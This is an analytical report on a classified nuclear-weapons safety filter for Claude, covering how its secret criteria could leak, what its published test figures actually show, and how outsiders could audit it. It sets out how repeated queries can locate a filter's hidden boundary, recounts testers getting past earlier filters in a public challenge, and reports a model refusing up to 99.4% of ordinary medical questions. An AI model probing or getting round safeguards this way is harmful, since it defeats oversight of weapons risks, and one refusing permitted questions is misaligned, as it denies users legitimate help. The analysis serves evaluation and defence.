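Laboratories handle this problem by running their tests on a sample known to contain what they are looking for. NNSA could do the same by having one team train a copy of Claude on twenty secret facts inside the secure cloud, and a second team that didn't know the facts probe it. If the second team recovered eighteen, the probes would be good at finding stored facts, and NNSA could publish the score without revealing any of them. The test wouldn't measure whether the probes reveal a model's ability to work out something it hasn't stored. NNSA has not said whether it has done a test like this.

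Anthropic replied in the WIRED article that much of its safety work, including the filter, involves building protections before a danger arrives. This is a good answer to the charge that the filter is moot, because a company that waited until its model could help build a bomb would have waited too long. But the reply doesn't answer the point about the probes. If the testers missed a weakness in an old model because they asked the wrong questions, they may miss it in a new one too.

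The argument is weakest at its last step, because NNSA's criteria need not depend on what Claude could do. NNSA's specialists would know what a weapons programme needs even if they had never used Claude, so they could write a good list of worrying conversations even if Claude failed all their questions. Anthropic says the red-teaming informed their choice of indicators, but they may also have relied heavily on what they already knew.

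Khlaaf could reply that little of this expertise would survive the review for release, because removing everything secret might leave something close to the common nuclear knowledge she considers inadequate. But an unclassified list can still benefit from its writers' secret knowledge, which tells them which public facts matter and which can be ignored, as the compiler of the glaze recipe knew.

On balance, her argument is a sound objection to treating the red-teaming as proof that Claude is safe or that the testers covered the subject. It is much less persuasive as a reason to think the filter is weak, because the filter's strength depends on how much of NNSA's expertise went into the list, and nobody can judge that without reading it.

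### Other government testers

Official bodies other than NNSA also examine AI models before or after their release. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings. Two months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. Axios reported that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president.

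The institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release and also tested Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the tests covered CBRN and cyber capabilities, its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and misalignment. Both bodies were also to receive a lightly redacted copy of Anthropic's capabilities report, which contains considerably more than the public gets.

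Testing for CBRN risks doesn't necessarily mean that either body asked hard questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes only the broad subjects of the tests and doesn't mention whether the testers used classified information. CAISI can draw on other agencies. For a week-long assessment of Opus 4.6's cyber abilities, it worked with what Anthropic calls "US Government partners", ran hundreds of challenges, and found previously unknown flaws in real software. A similar assessment for nuclear weapons would presumably need people from NNSA.

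By June 2026, President Trump had signed an order creating a broader voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press report published by NDTV.

The same report shows how the results of classified testing can reach the public when nobody has prepared a version for release. US intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in some of the government's most secure computer systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had broken into almost all of the classified systems within hours. An anonymous official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean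 it could have exploited them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public could not tell which account was correct.

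## What a filter's decisions reveal about its criteria

A filter can also reveal secret criteria to the public, even if nobody with access leaks them. Users can usually see when a filter blocks an answer, and each visible decision shows whether the criteria cover that conversation. One decision reveals little, but anyone can send many queries to a public AI model.

### Ten answers

In the tile factory, the process works only above a secret temperature, 730 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Suppose that the filter blocks exactly the questions about temperatures above 730, and that somebody always asks about the middle of the range still in doubt:

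| Temperature in the question | Filter's decision | Boundaries still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Allowed | 501 |
| 750 | Blocked | 250 |
| 625 | Allowed | 125 |
| 687 | Allowed | 63 |
| 718 | Allowed | 32 |
| 734 | Blocked | 16 |
| 726 | Allowed | 8 |
| 730 | Allowed | 4 |
| 732 | Blocked | 2 |
| 731 | Blocked | 1 |

Ten answers are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, slightly more than the 1,000 temperatures at the start.

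If the company's list has a guard band and covers everything "above 600", ten answers reveal 600 instead of the classified temperature. The questioner then knows what an engineer with the list knows, and 400 temperatures remain possible. Further questions can't narrow these down, because the filter treats 650 and 900 alike.

A real filter's criteria are harder to infer from its decisions. Conversations differ in subject, detail and purpose rather than along a single scale, and a refusal may come from a flaw in the training examples or from the AI model's own caution. These complications slow an outsider down, but nobody designed them to protect a secret, and better engineering would remove some of them.

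### The data-processing inequality

The guard band example illustrates a general result from information theory. Call the secret S, the list L, the government's feedback during development F, and all the decisions that outsiders ever see D. The uncertainty about the secret, H(S), is about 10 bits for 1,000 equally likely temperatures. The standard measure of a leak, as *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) sets it out, is the drop in uncertainty:

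I(S; D) = H(S) − H(S | D)

Here H(S | D) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the decisions.

A company that never saw the secret can build its filter only from the list, the feedback and its own knowledge. If its own knowledge has no bearing on the secret, the secret can influence the decisions only through the list and the feedback:

S → (L, F) → D

The data-processing inequality then states that

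I(S; D) ≤ I(S; L, F)

A filter's decisions cannot reveal more about the classified criteria than the list and the government feedback used to build the filter. An engineer who had both could rebuild the filter and reproduce its decisions, so she would learn nothing new about the criteria by seeing them. Someone who sees only the decisions cannot learn more than she can.

For example, rounding the secret down to a multiple of 200 reveals 2.3 bits, and if the company gets no other help, even a million filter decisions cannot reveal more. If the government instead trains a filter directly on the exact secret, the filter's decisions could reveal up to the full 10 bits.

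Although the inequality protects the secret, a filter that visibly blocks answers could gradually reveal every entry on the list, including entries that the company has promised not to pass on. Officials would be wise to write each entry assuming that a patient user will eventually work it out.

A small leak can also reveal the whole secret to someone with outside knowledge. Suppose a rival already knows from the factory's fuel bills that the secret is 450, 590 or 730. He can then work out from the entry "above 600" that it is 730, although the entry gives him only 1.6 bits (log₂ 3). A company's knowledge of the public literature complicates the calculation in a similar way, since a published guess may be correct. The inequality still holds if every uncertainty in it is measured given what the public already knows. To use it, a reviewer therefore has to estimate what outsiders know, which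 Bethe and Kidder could not agree on.

The measure is also an average, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) warns that an average can mislead when an attacker sees only a few outputs. For example, an official might write "every temperature" on the list for 999 of the 1,000 possible secrets, but the exact figure for the remaining one. The average leak is about 0.01 bits, but in that one case the list reveals the whole secret. An alternative measure in the same paper, based on the chance of guessing the secret, shows the risk more clearly, because that chance doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. According to *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), only a relaxed form of the inequality is guaranteed for a single observed run of a system. The engineer with the list still learns nothing from the filter in any run, but a low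 average does not prove that a particular list is safe.

### Feedback from the government

A reviewer can check the list once, as a finished document, but feedback arrives in small pieces while the company is building the filter. When NNSA confirms or rejects a label, its reply gives the engineer at most one bit of information on average, and a full bit only if she thought both replies equally likely. If she was 95% sure of her label, the average is about 0.3 bits, because she learns almost nothing from a confirmation but more than 4 bits from a rare correction. With some 300 synthetic prompts, one round of replies can carry up to 300 bits on average, about thirty times what it takes to locate the tile temperature.

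Whether those bits concern the secret depends on what the official checks before he replies. Suppose the list covers everything "above 600" and the filter flags a synthetic question about 700 degrees, which the official knows is harmless. If he checks the question against the list, he says the flag is correct, and the engineer learns nothing. If he checks it against the secret, he says the flag is wrong, and she learns that the secret is at least 700.

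Nine replies of the second kind would be enough to find the secret among the 400 remaining temperatures, even if the engineer were not looking for it. She would correct the filter as instructed, and its boundary would move from 600 towards 730, where the public could find it.

An official who corrects false positives inside a guard band removes the band. He would be under some pressure to do so, because the repeated tests were meant to improve precision and a guard band deliberately lowers it. Neither side has said whether NNSA's reviewers judged the prompts by the list or by everything they knew.

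Confirmation may also conflict with the no-comment policy. The Department of Energy's rule covers comments on information in the open literature, and NNSA could argue that labelling a company's invented question is not a comment on any publication. But a question can contain a claim, as in "Why does the tile process fail below 730 degrees?" An official who marks that question concerning, and the same question about 530 degrees benign, has in effect commented on which figure is right.

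Under a second paragraph of the rule, people with access who put possibly classified information from the open literature into new material must send that material for review. This would include any example prompts for Anthropic in which NNSA's staff had used such information. The agency could sensibly take a similar precaution with replies by judging prompts only by the released list, keeping a record of every reply, and having a reviewer read the whole record, since replies that are harmless individually may be harmful together. NNSA has not disclosed whether it did this.

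### What labels revealed about diplomatic secrets

Real criteria are more complicated than a temperature, so labels may not reveal them in practice. The most detailed public evidence comes from diplomacy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) studied 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s that the US government had released. Officials had originally marked 368,043 of them Unclassified, 280,251 Limited Official Use, 270,477 Confidential and 62,312 Secret.

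The researchers did not give their software the rules behind the markings. It received the words of each message along with the subject line, keywords, topic tags, responsible office, sender and recipient. They tried twelve learning methods, combined the best seven in a weighted vote, and tested the result on cables that they had held back from training:

| Task | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
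|---|---|---|---|
| Find any restricted cable | 90% | 19% | 89% |
| Find Confidential and Secret cables | 78% | 8% | 84% |
| The same, leaving out Limited Official Use | 92% | 6% | 93% |
| Find Secret cables only | 62% | 1% | 80% |

The study's abstract gives "<11% false positives" for the first task, but this is the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The software wrongly flagged 19% of all the unclassified cables. Its accuracy on the last task was 96.6%, only three percentage points higher than the 93.6% it would have achieved by never predicting "Secret".

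Labels can reveal a rule only to the extent that officials follow one when assigning them. The scores improved when the researchers left out Limited Official Use, a marking that had no clear definition.

The labels showed which subjects the government protected. Officials had marked as Secret 73% of the cables with the keyword "mutual force reductions", but only 5 of the 4,213 with the keyword "meats". The reason for secrecy was not always clear, however. One Secret cable only confirmed a hotel booking in Egypt for two visitors, and its text did not explain why that was sensitive.

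Some of the software's success may have come from classification markings left in the text. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, used leaked cables that often still contained these markings, such as an "(S)" at the start of a paragraph. A simple method based on word frequencies reached 99% accuracy on the raw cables but only 86% on 16,000 cables from which they had removed the markings. They warn that earlier studies of leaked cables may have overstated their results for this reason.

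Souza and colleagues used an official release instead of the leak, but they don't describe removing markings either. They also report finding hundreds of cables that the database wrongly listed as unclassified, including one whose text clearly showed that it had been confidential. The software may have caught some of these mistakes by reading a marking, but its scores were well below 99%, so the markings cannot have revealed every label. The best model that Zainab and colleagues tested still reached 89% without markings, so a cable's content is a good predictor of how officials will label it.

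The State Department now uses this fact to save labour. It trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about which cables from 1995 and 1996 to release, then compared the model's decisions with theirs on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. Government Executive (2023) reports that they matched around 96% of the time. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review division, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the model was correct on 99.29% of its decisions to release a cable but only 81.43% of its decisions to withhold one.

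After retraining on a sample from 1998, the model sorted that year's 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 undecided. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

The department built the model from reviewers' decisions alone, and it roughly reproduces their criteria. It copies what reviewers do, which does not always follow the guidance. In one check of 405 cables that the model had marked for withholding, human reviewers agreed on 58%, when the department had expected 85%. The shortfall was due to a misreading of the declassification guidance, according to slides published by the National Academies.

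All of these models learned from far more labels than the few hundred that NNSA checked. Diplomatic cables also differ from weapons physics, and predicting most labels correctly is easier than finding an exact boundary. But a few hundred labels can reveal a lot about a simple criterion. If an official judged 300 questions at random temperatures against the tile secret, the gap between the highest temperature judged harmless and the lowest judged concerning would average about seven degrees.

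### Defences and their costs

A company can hide a filter's decisions from users by having it silently flag conversations for later review. Users see the same behaviour whether or not a conversation is flagged, so they learn nothing about the criteria. Anthropic's monitoring of nuclear conversations fits this approach. The drawback is that a dangerous question may get an answer. If the company later suspends a user's account, that reveals some information about the criteria, although the suspension comes late and could relate to any of dozens of conversations.

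Agencies have a similar defence when they may "neither confirm nor deny" that a document exists, but it works only if they give the same reply when there is no document. A filter that blocks answers cannot use this method, because it would have to block every answer or none to treat all questions alike.

A filter that blocks content can reveal less about its criteria by giving coarse answers. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, while a score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits and shows how near the boundary a conversation lies. One verdict on a whole conversation also reveals less than a verdict on each message. *Automated U.S Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difference in cables, which carry a label for each paragraph and take their overall label from the most sensitive one. A reader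 who sees only the overall label does not know which paragraph determined it.

The government can also give less detailed feedback. If an official reports how many of ten labels are right, rather than which ones, the reply carries at most 3.5 bits instead of 10. But the engineers then have to guess which labels to correct.

Coarse answers slow the leak but don't stop it, since ten of the coarsest possible answers were enough to locate the tile temperature. A guard band limits how much can leak in total, however many questions people ask. It has to be in place before the company receives the list, and it lasts only until someone removes it as an error.

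Adding random errors to a filter's decisions could also blur the boundary, but each error would either let a dangerous answer through or turn away a harmless user. Statisticians sometimes add such errors to survey data to protect respondents, because the errors largely cancel out in a total over thousands of people. They don't cancel out in a safety filter, where each decision concerns a single conversation.

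Suppose that a filter would otherwise be perfect, and that its operator makes it reverse a fixed share of its decisions at random. A million conversations include 100 dangerous ones. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) equates the worst-case leak with the capacity of a communication channel, and for random reversals there is a simple formula for that capacity. With an error rate e, each answer carries at most 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. Dividing the 10 bits of the secret by this figure gives the smallest number of answers that could, on average, reveal it:

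| Share of decisions reversed | Most bits per answer | Answers needed, at least | Dangerous conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 | 1 | 9,999 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 10 | 99,990 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 | 25 | 249,975 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 343 | 40 | 399,960 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | 50 | 499,950 |

At an error rate of 10%, the filter misses ten dangerous conversations and flags almost 100,000 harmless ones, and its precision falls from 100% to 0.09%. The secret stays hidden for perhaps nine more answers. The answers reveal nothing only when the error rate reaches 50%, at which point the filter's decisions are no better than chance.

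The operator could restrict the errors to false alarms, so that the filter never deliberately lets a dangerous conversation through. The guard band from 600 to 730 wrongly blocks 18% of harmless questions about tiles, but no number of answers would be enough to find 730. Random false alarms at the same rate would turn away just as many harmless users, and about sixteen answers could still be enough to find it.

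## What the published test results show

When Anthropic announced the nuclear filter, it published three results from what it called preliminary testing. The filter flagged 94.8% of the concerning synthetic prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the calculations below, which use only these four figures.

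The test shows that the filter handles prompts like these well. It is too small to show that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is what Anthropic took the results to suggest.

### The make-up of the test

The filter made no mistakes on benign prompts, so all its errors were misses. It got 5.2% of the concerning prompts wrong, and these errors came to 3.8% of all prompts. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

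0.052 × p = 0.038

and p is about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would be concerning and 81 benign.

The real total must have differed slightly from 300 prompts, because 11 mistakes in 300 would give 96.3% accuracy and 12 would give 96.0%, not 96.2%. The first totals above 300 that fit all the percentages are 312 to 319, each with 12 misses. The benign group would then have had between 79 and 90 prompts, so 81 is close enough to use.

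Overall accuracy is the least informative of the three results because it depends on this mix of concerning and benign prompts. Anthropic rounded it to 96% in the opening of its announcement. The same filter would have scored 97.4% on a test with equal numbers of each. A useless filter that flagged everything would have scored 73% on Anthropic's test. In real use, where nearly every conversation is benign, a filter that flagged nothing would score above 99%.

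### No errors in 81 tests

A filter can score perfectly on 81 benign prompts and still have a false positive rate above zero. If it wrongly flags one benign prompt in a hundred, its chance of getting all 81 right is 0.99⁸¹, or 44%.

Statisticians usually ask how high the error rate could be before a perfect score became a one-in-twenty event. For n tests and an error rate f, they solve

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

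When f is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 81 benign prompts, it gives 3/81, or 3.7%. The filter's true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out rates up to about 3.7%.

The detection rate of 94.8% was measured on more prompts, 219 in total. The standard calculation for a proportion (a Wilson interval) gives a range of roughly 91% to 97%, so the filter would miss between three and nine of every hundred concerning prompts of this type. It is very unlikely to miss as many as a quarter of them.

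To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without an error (3/0.001), or about 4,700 with one error. Benign prompts are easier to write than concerning ones because questions about reactor coursework, radiotherapy or arms treaties involve no secrets. NNSA would need to check only those that came close to weapons work. But Anthropic's test had nearly three concerning prompts for every benign one, which is a poor mix for measuring false positives.

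### When dangerous conversations are rare

Suppose that a million conversations about nuclear subjects include 100 that are really concerning. That number is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published an estimate. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the filter catches about 95 of them and misses five. The number of false flags depends on a rate that the test barely constrains:

| True false positive rate | Chance of a perfect score on 81 benign prompts | False flags per million | Precision |
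|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 44% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 49% |

Precision was 100% in the test, but the published results are compatible with very different precision in real use. A reviewer might have to read two flagged conversations to find a concerning one, or nearly 400. The estimate also depends on how rare concerning conversations are assumed to be. If 1,000 of the million conversations were concerning, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give a precision of 49% instead of 9%.

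Axios first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations that the filter had labelled harmful, then corrected its story to say they were harmful conversations labelled benign. In the example above, the original version would mean about 52,000 false flags, while the corrected version means five missed harmful conversations.

A filter with a precision of 0.3% can still be useful as a first stage, with a slower and more careful check reviewing what it flags. It would have cut a million conversations to about 37,000 and raised the share of concerning ones from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 390. In one of the two-stage systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first filter passed about 10% of all traffic to the second. If a second check of the nuclear flags dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept 95% of the true ones, about 370 false and 90 true flags would remain, for a precision of 20%. Anthropic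 uses hierarchical summarization for this kind of second check but has not published its error rates.

The uncertainty is therefore tolerable while Anthropic only monitors conversations. If the filter blocked answers, it could block them for 37,000 people before anyone reviewed their questions.

### Similar prompts

The ranges so far treat each prompt as a separate trial. But many of the prompts are probably variations on the same NNSA examples, and a filter that handles one variation correctly will tend to handle the rest correctly too.

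Suppose again that there were 30 examples with ten variations each. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a group are by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To find how many independent tests the prompts are worth, they divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group, here ten. For 219 concerning and 81 benign prompts, this gives approximately:

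| Similarity within each group (ρ) | Concerning prompts are worth | Benign prompts are worth | Range for the detection rate | False positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219 tests | 81 tests | 91% to 97% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 40 tests | 15 tests | 83% to 99% | 18% |
| 1 | 22 tests | 8 tests | 77% to 99% | 31% |

(The last column uses the full formula, because 3/n is too rough for such small numbers.)

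Corrections of this sort can be large in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, reports that standard errors can more than triple once they account for related items, and cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the figure. If the standard errors in the nuclear test tripled, its results would be only as precise as those from a ninth as many prompts, or 24 concerning and nine benign. Nobody outside the project knows how large the correction should be, because Anthropic has not disclosed how many examples it started from.

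Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that simulated social media posts written by a model for a different test still had redundant, artificial phrasing. Anthropic treated the test's scores as a rough comparison between models, not as a measure of how the models would perform in realistic settings.

How similar the misses are to one another also affects how worrying they are. Twelve misses scattered over many subjects would suggest that the filter fails only occasionally. Someone working on a weapon would probably have several conversations, and if the filter missed each one independently with a probability of 5.2%, it would miss three in a row only about once in 7,000 times. But if ten of the misses were variations on one example, the filter may be unable to detect a whole subject, and it could miss every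 conversation that person has about it. Anthropic could publish how many original examples the misses came from without naming the subjects.

### Easy prompts

A test that leaves out hard cases can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. Anthropic wrote that its synthetic data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges", whereas real traffic was more complex and often fell into grey areas. Suppose that 90% of benign nuclear conversations are clear and the filter flags none of them, but it flags a fifth of the other 10%. Its false positive rate is then 2%, or 20,000 false flags per million benign conversations. A test made only of clear examples would measure a rate of zero, and adding more of them would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

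A recent study of medical questions shows how much refusal rates can depend on which benign questions a test uses. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of ordinary questions from eight standard test sets, depending on the set. The highest rate was on a set asking for possible diagnoses of rare diseases, where the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of those 1,122. The researchers could not fully explain the pattern, and they did not test nuclear subjects.

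The refusal rate varied even within a single set. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the model refused 17.4%. Okonkwo and colleagues' breakdown implies that it refused about 30% of the basic-science questions but only 3% of the more clinical ones. A tester who happened to pick 81 clinical questions would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no refusals, compared with practically zero for 81 basic-science questions.

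The benign prompts in the nuclear test could have had a similar bias. A perfect score was easier to get if most of them were about energy policy and radiotherapy than if many were about the metallurgy of plutonium or the history of weapon design. Anthropic has described the benign category only as energy, medicine and policy, so readers can't tell how hard the prompts were.

Repeated testing could also have inflated the result. If Anthropic reused the same prompts after adjusting the filter, the final score partly reflects fixes for mistakes the engineers already knew about. Using new prompts in the last round would avoid this, but Anthropic has not said whether it did so.

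### Agreement with the list and detection of danger

The expected labels presumably came from the indicator list. If so, the score measures only agreement with the list. If the list omits a subject, the test probably omits it too. The mistyped entry for the tile process illustrated this limitation, and even a very large test with varied, difficult and fresh prompts would have it.

Suppose that the list covers a share c of all dangerous conversations, and that the filter flags 94.8% of those. The share of dangerous conversations it catches is then

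c × 94.8%

plus any that it flags by luck. If the list covers 90% of the danger, the filter catches about 85%. If it covers half, the filter catches about 47%. Both filters would score 94.8% in a test drawn from the list. Nothing in the published results helps to estimate c, and NNSA may not know it either.

The figure of zero false positives has the same weakness. If NNSA included guard bands in its list, the test would count flags on harmless questions inside those bands as correct, so the true false positive rate could be well above 3.7%.

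The 94.8% figure comes closer to measuring danger if NNSA's reviewers judged the prompts by everything they knew, not just by the released list. But sharing judgments made that way could reveal the secret boundary, so an official who wants to protect it has to accept a less informative test.

The test measured only the filter, so a missed prompt does not necessarily mean that somebody would have received dangerous help. Claude might have refused or given a wrong answer, or another safeguard might have blocked the response.

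### Results since August 2025

Anthropic's announcement gave examples of the filter's successes and mistakes in real use, but no rates. The company did not publish how many conversations the filter had checked or flagged, or how many of the flags were correct. No later figures for the nuclear filter appear to be public.

The closest published figure to a flagging rate in live use comes from a separate Anthropic filter that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that it flagged 0.05% of Claude's traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. They measured the new rate by running the filter on real conversations without letting it block anything.

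This rate is low, but it isn't a false positive rate for nuclear questions. It is the share of all conversations that were flagged, correctly or incorrectly, and most of those conversations have nothing to do with weapons or the sciences behind them. If one conversation in a thousand touched on the subjects the filter covers, a flag rate of 0.05% could mean that the filter flagged half of those conversations.

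The same type of count would be much more useful if it covered only nuclear conversations. If the filter flagged 0.2% of a large sample of nuclear conversations, nearly all of them benign, its false positive rate could not be much above 0.2%, because false flags can't outnumber total flags. Anthropic could obtain this figure without writing new prompts or asking NNSA to label anything, and could publish it without revealing the criteria.

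Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The filter may have found no serious attempts, or Anthropic may have reported such attempts only to the government. The company selected the most notable cases, so it could also have left out a few minor nuclear ones.

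The detection rate would be much harder to measure in real use than the false positive rate. In the example of a million conversations, the five that the filter missed are among more than 960,000 that it did not flag, even at the highest false positive rate in the table. A reviewer choosing unflagged conversations at random would have to read nearly 200,000 to find one miss, and would then need to know enough about weapons to recognise it. Anthropic will probably have to keep measuring detection with prompts written for the purpose.

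## How outsiders could check the filter

Nearly everything the public knows about the nuclear filter's accuracy comes from Anthropic and NNSA, which built it. A historian, a rival company or a member of Congress might want to check any of four claims:

- Identity: the filter now running is the one Anthropic tested.
- Score: the filter does as well as stated on a test its builders have not seen.
- Scope: the criteria cover help with nuclear weapons and nothing else.
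- Coverage: the criteria capture the conversations that are really dangerous.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a company runs exactly the blue-glaze filter it tested, and the filter agrees with the government's list on 95% of hidden questions. The list might still have an entry on the workshop's unpaid taxes, which have nothing to do with forgery, but none on deceiving dealers.

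### Public tests with harmless questions

Outsiders can look for overblocking without any special access. A tester writes several hundred questions that specialists agree are harmless, sends them to the model, and counts the refusals. She then sends the same questions to a model without the filter, because some refusals come from the model itself. She publishes the questions so that others can repeat the test.

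Outsiders can detect a good deal of overblocking with public question sets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which engineers retrained a filter to resist new attacks. The filter's false positive rate on the biology questions in a public set of graduate-level science problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anyone with access to a filter that visibly blocks answers could make the same kind of measurement, but nobody appears to have published one for nuclear questions.

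A public test can also give some evidence of whether an agency has added topics to the list because they embarrass it. A tester could ask the model 200 questions about accidents at weapons plants and 200 similar ones about accidents at chemical works. If the model refused 30 of the first set and two of the second, the agency would need to explain the difference. It might have a good reason, since a guard band could cover some details of how a weapons plant works.

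An outside tester cannot check the filter's coverage by sending it questions, because she would need dangerous ones and, with the criteria classified, could not tell which of them mattered. If she found a serious gap, she could not safely publish it.

The method also fails if the filter flags questions without telling the user, as Anthropic's monitoring filter may do, because a tester could not tell which questions were flagged, however many they sent.

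### Auditors and legislators with clearances

People with clearances can read the criteria themselves, and some work outside the office that wrote them. They include the Energy Department's inspector general and cleared staff at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress and often publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports. Members of Congress get access to classified information because of the office they hold, and committee staff can hold clearances.

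A thorough audit might go as follows:

1. The auditors write a few hundred dangerous and harmless conversations from their own knowledge, before they see the indicator list.
2. They read the list and count how many of the dangerous conversations it covers.
3. They look for entries that have no connection with weapons, and ask the officials who wrote them to justify them.
4. They run a copy of the filter on all the conversations in a secure facility.
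5. A reviewer clears a short public statement of the results.

Auditors would need to write their test conversations before reading the list, because otherwise they would tend to think of the same dangers as its writers. If the list covered 170 of 200 independently written conversations, its estimated coverage would be 85%, with a margin of error from 79% to 89%. Outsiders cannot calculate this figure from Anthropic's published test results. Publishing only the total would reveal very little about any particular secret, although officials might hesitate to announce a low one.

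Legislators are better suited to checking whether the list of restricted topics is too broad than whether it leaves something out. They can demand to know why a weapons list includes an entry about plant accidents, but most of them could not spot a missing point of metallurgy. Physicists could, and two separate teams of them could review the list and publish how often they agreed.

The public would still have to trust the findings of auditors with security clearances, so those auditors should not depend on NNSA for their next contract. NNSA's specialists reviewed the results of Anthropic's test prompts, but they were checking their own agency's criteria. Nobody has announced an independent audit of the filter by people with clearances, and none appears to have taken place.

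### Redacted safety reports

A company can also publish its safety case with the sensitive parts removed. Anthropic did this in May 2025 for the protections on its more capable models. It wrote a full internal report, then removed proprietary information, anything that could help an attacker, and analyses it still considered preliminary.

Readers can still follow the argument from the remaining text. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need a dependable way around the filters, so Anthropic concentrates on making dependable methods rare and blocking them quickly. A reader who knows no secrets can object that a person might get a good plan from a few answers and carry it out without further help. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but leaves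 it out of its main analysis.

The report also acknowledges that a public challenge tested earlier filters than the ones Anthropic deployed. In that challenge, 339 testers got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four obtained answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The deployed filters were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust as a result.

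Outsiders have a harder time judging how much dangerous material the filters catch. Anthropic reported that a version close to release blocked 64.6% of the questions in one public set on hazardous knowledge and 72.3% in another on virology. It had not expected 100%, because the writers of those sets had left out the most dangerous questions. It also reported blocking 100% of the material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unblocked third of the first set was harmless, because Anthropic keeps the details of what it considers dangerous "internal only".

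The report came out three months before the nuclear filter, and all its test figures concern biology or chemistry. A similar report on that filter could include how many indicators the list has and which office approved them. A trusted reader could also compare the full and redacted versions and publicly confirm that the removed passages don't contradict the conclusions.

### Hashed answer keys

Outsiders can use cryptography to check some claims without trusting whoever makes them. Many of these methods use a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash. Websites store hashes of passwords so they can check what a user types without keeping the password itself.

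Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applied the idea to exams for AI models on dangerous subjects:

1. Several experts each write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question and send the results to an organiser.
2. The organiser passes the questions, without the answers, to the other experts, who answer and hash them in the same way.
3. The organiser discards questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes differ. The organiser never sees an answer in readable form.
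4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. Anyone testing a model hashes its answers and counts the matches.

An answer that differs by one character gives a completely different hash, so every question needs a single, unambiguous answer. The answer must also be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash one guess after another until one matches. Bricman recommends hindering this with a deliberately slow hash calculation, and gives settings at which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute.

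That would not protect the tile factory. Its secret is one of 1,000 temperatures, so a single core would find it in less than 17 hours. If the secret were which of the machine's ten settings matters, ten minutes would be enough. Searching a billion possibilities would take one core about 1,900 years, but 10,000 cores only ten weeks. A good language model would shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first.

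Even if nobody could guess an answer by brute force, NNSA would have a problem, because the company would learn from a match that government experts considered the model's answer correct. The no-comment policy is meant to prevent that sort of confirmation. A failure would be less trustworthy than a match, since a company or a model could give wrong answers on purpose and, as Bricman points out, the method cannot ensure that the tested party is honest.

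A hashed exam cannot test a filter, because the filter gives only two answers, "concerning" and "benign", and anyone could hash both to find the correct one. The exam measures what the AI model knows, which may help show how much a filter is needed.

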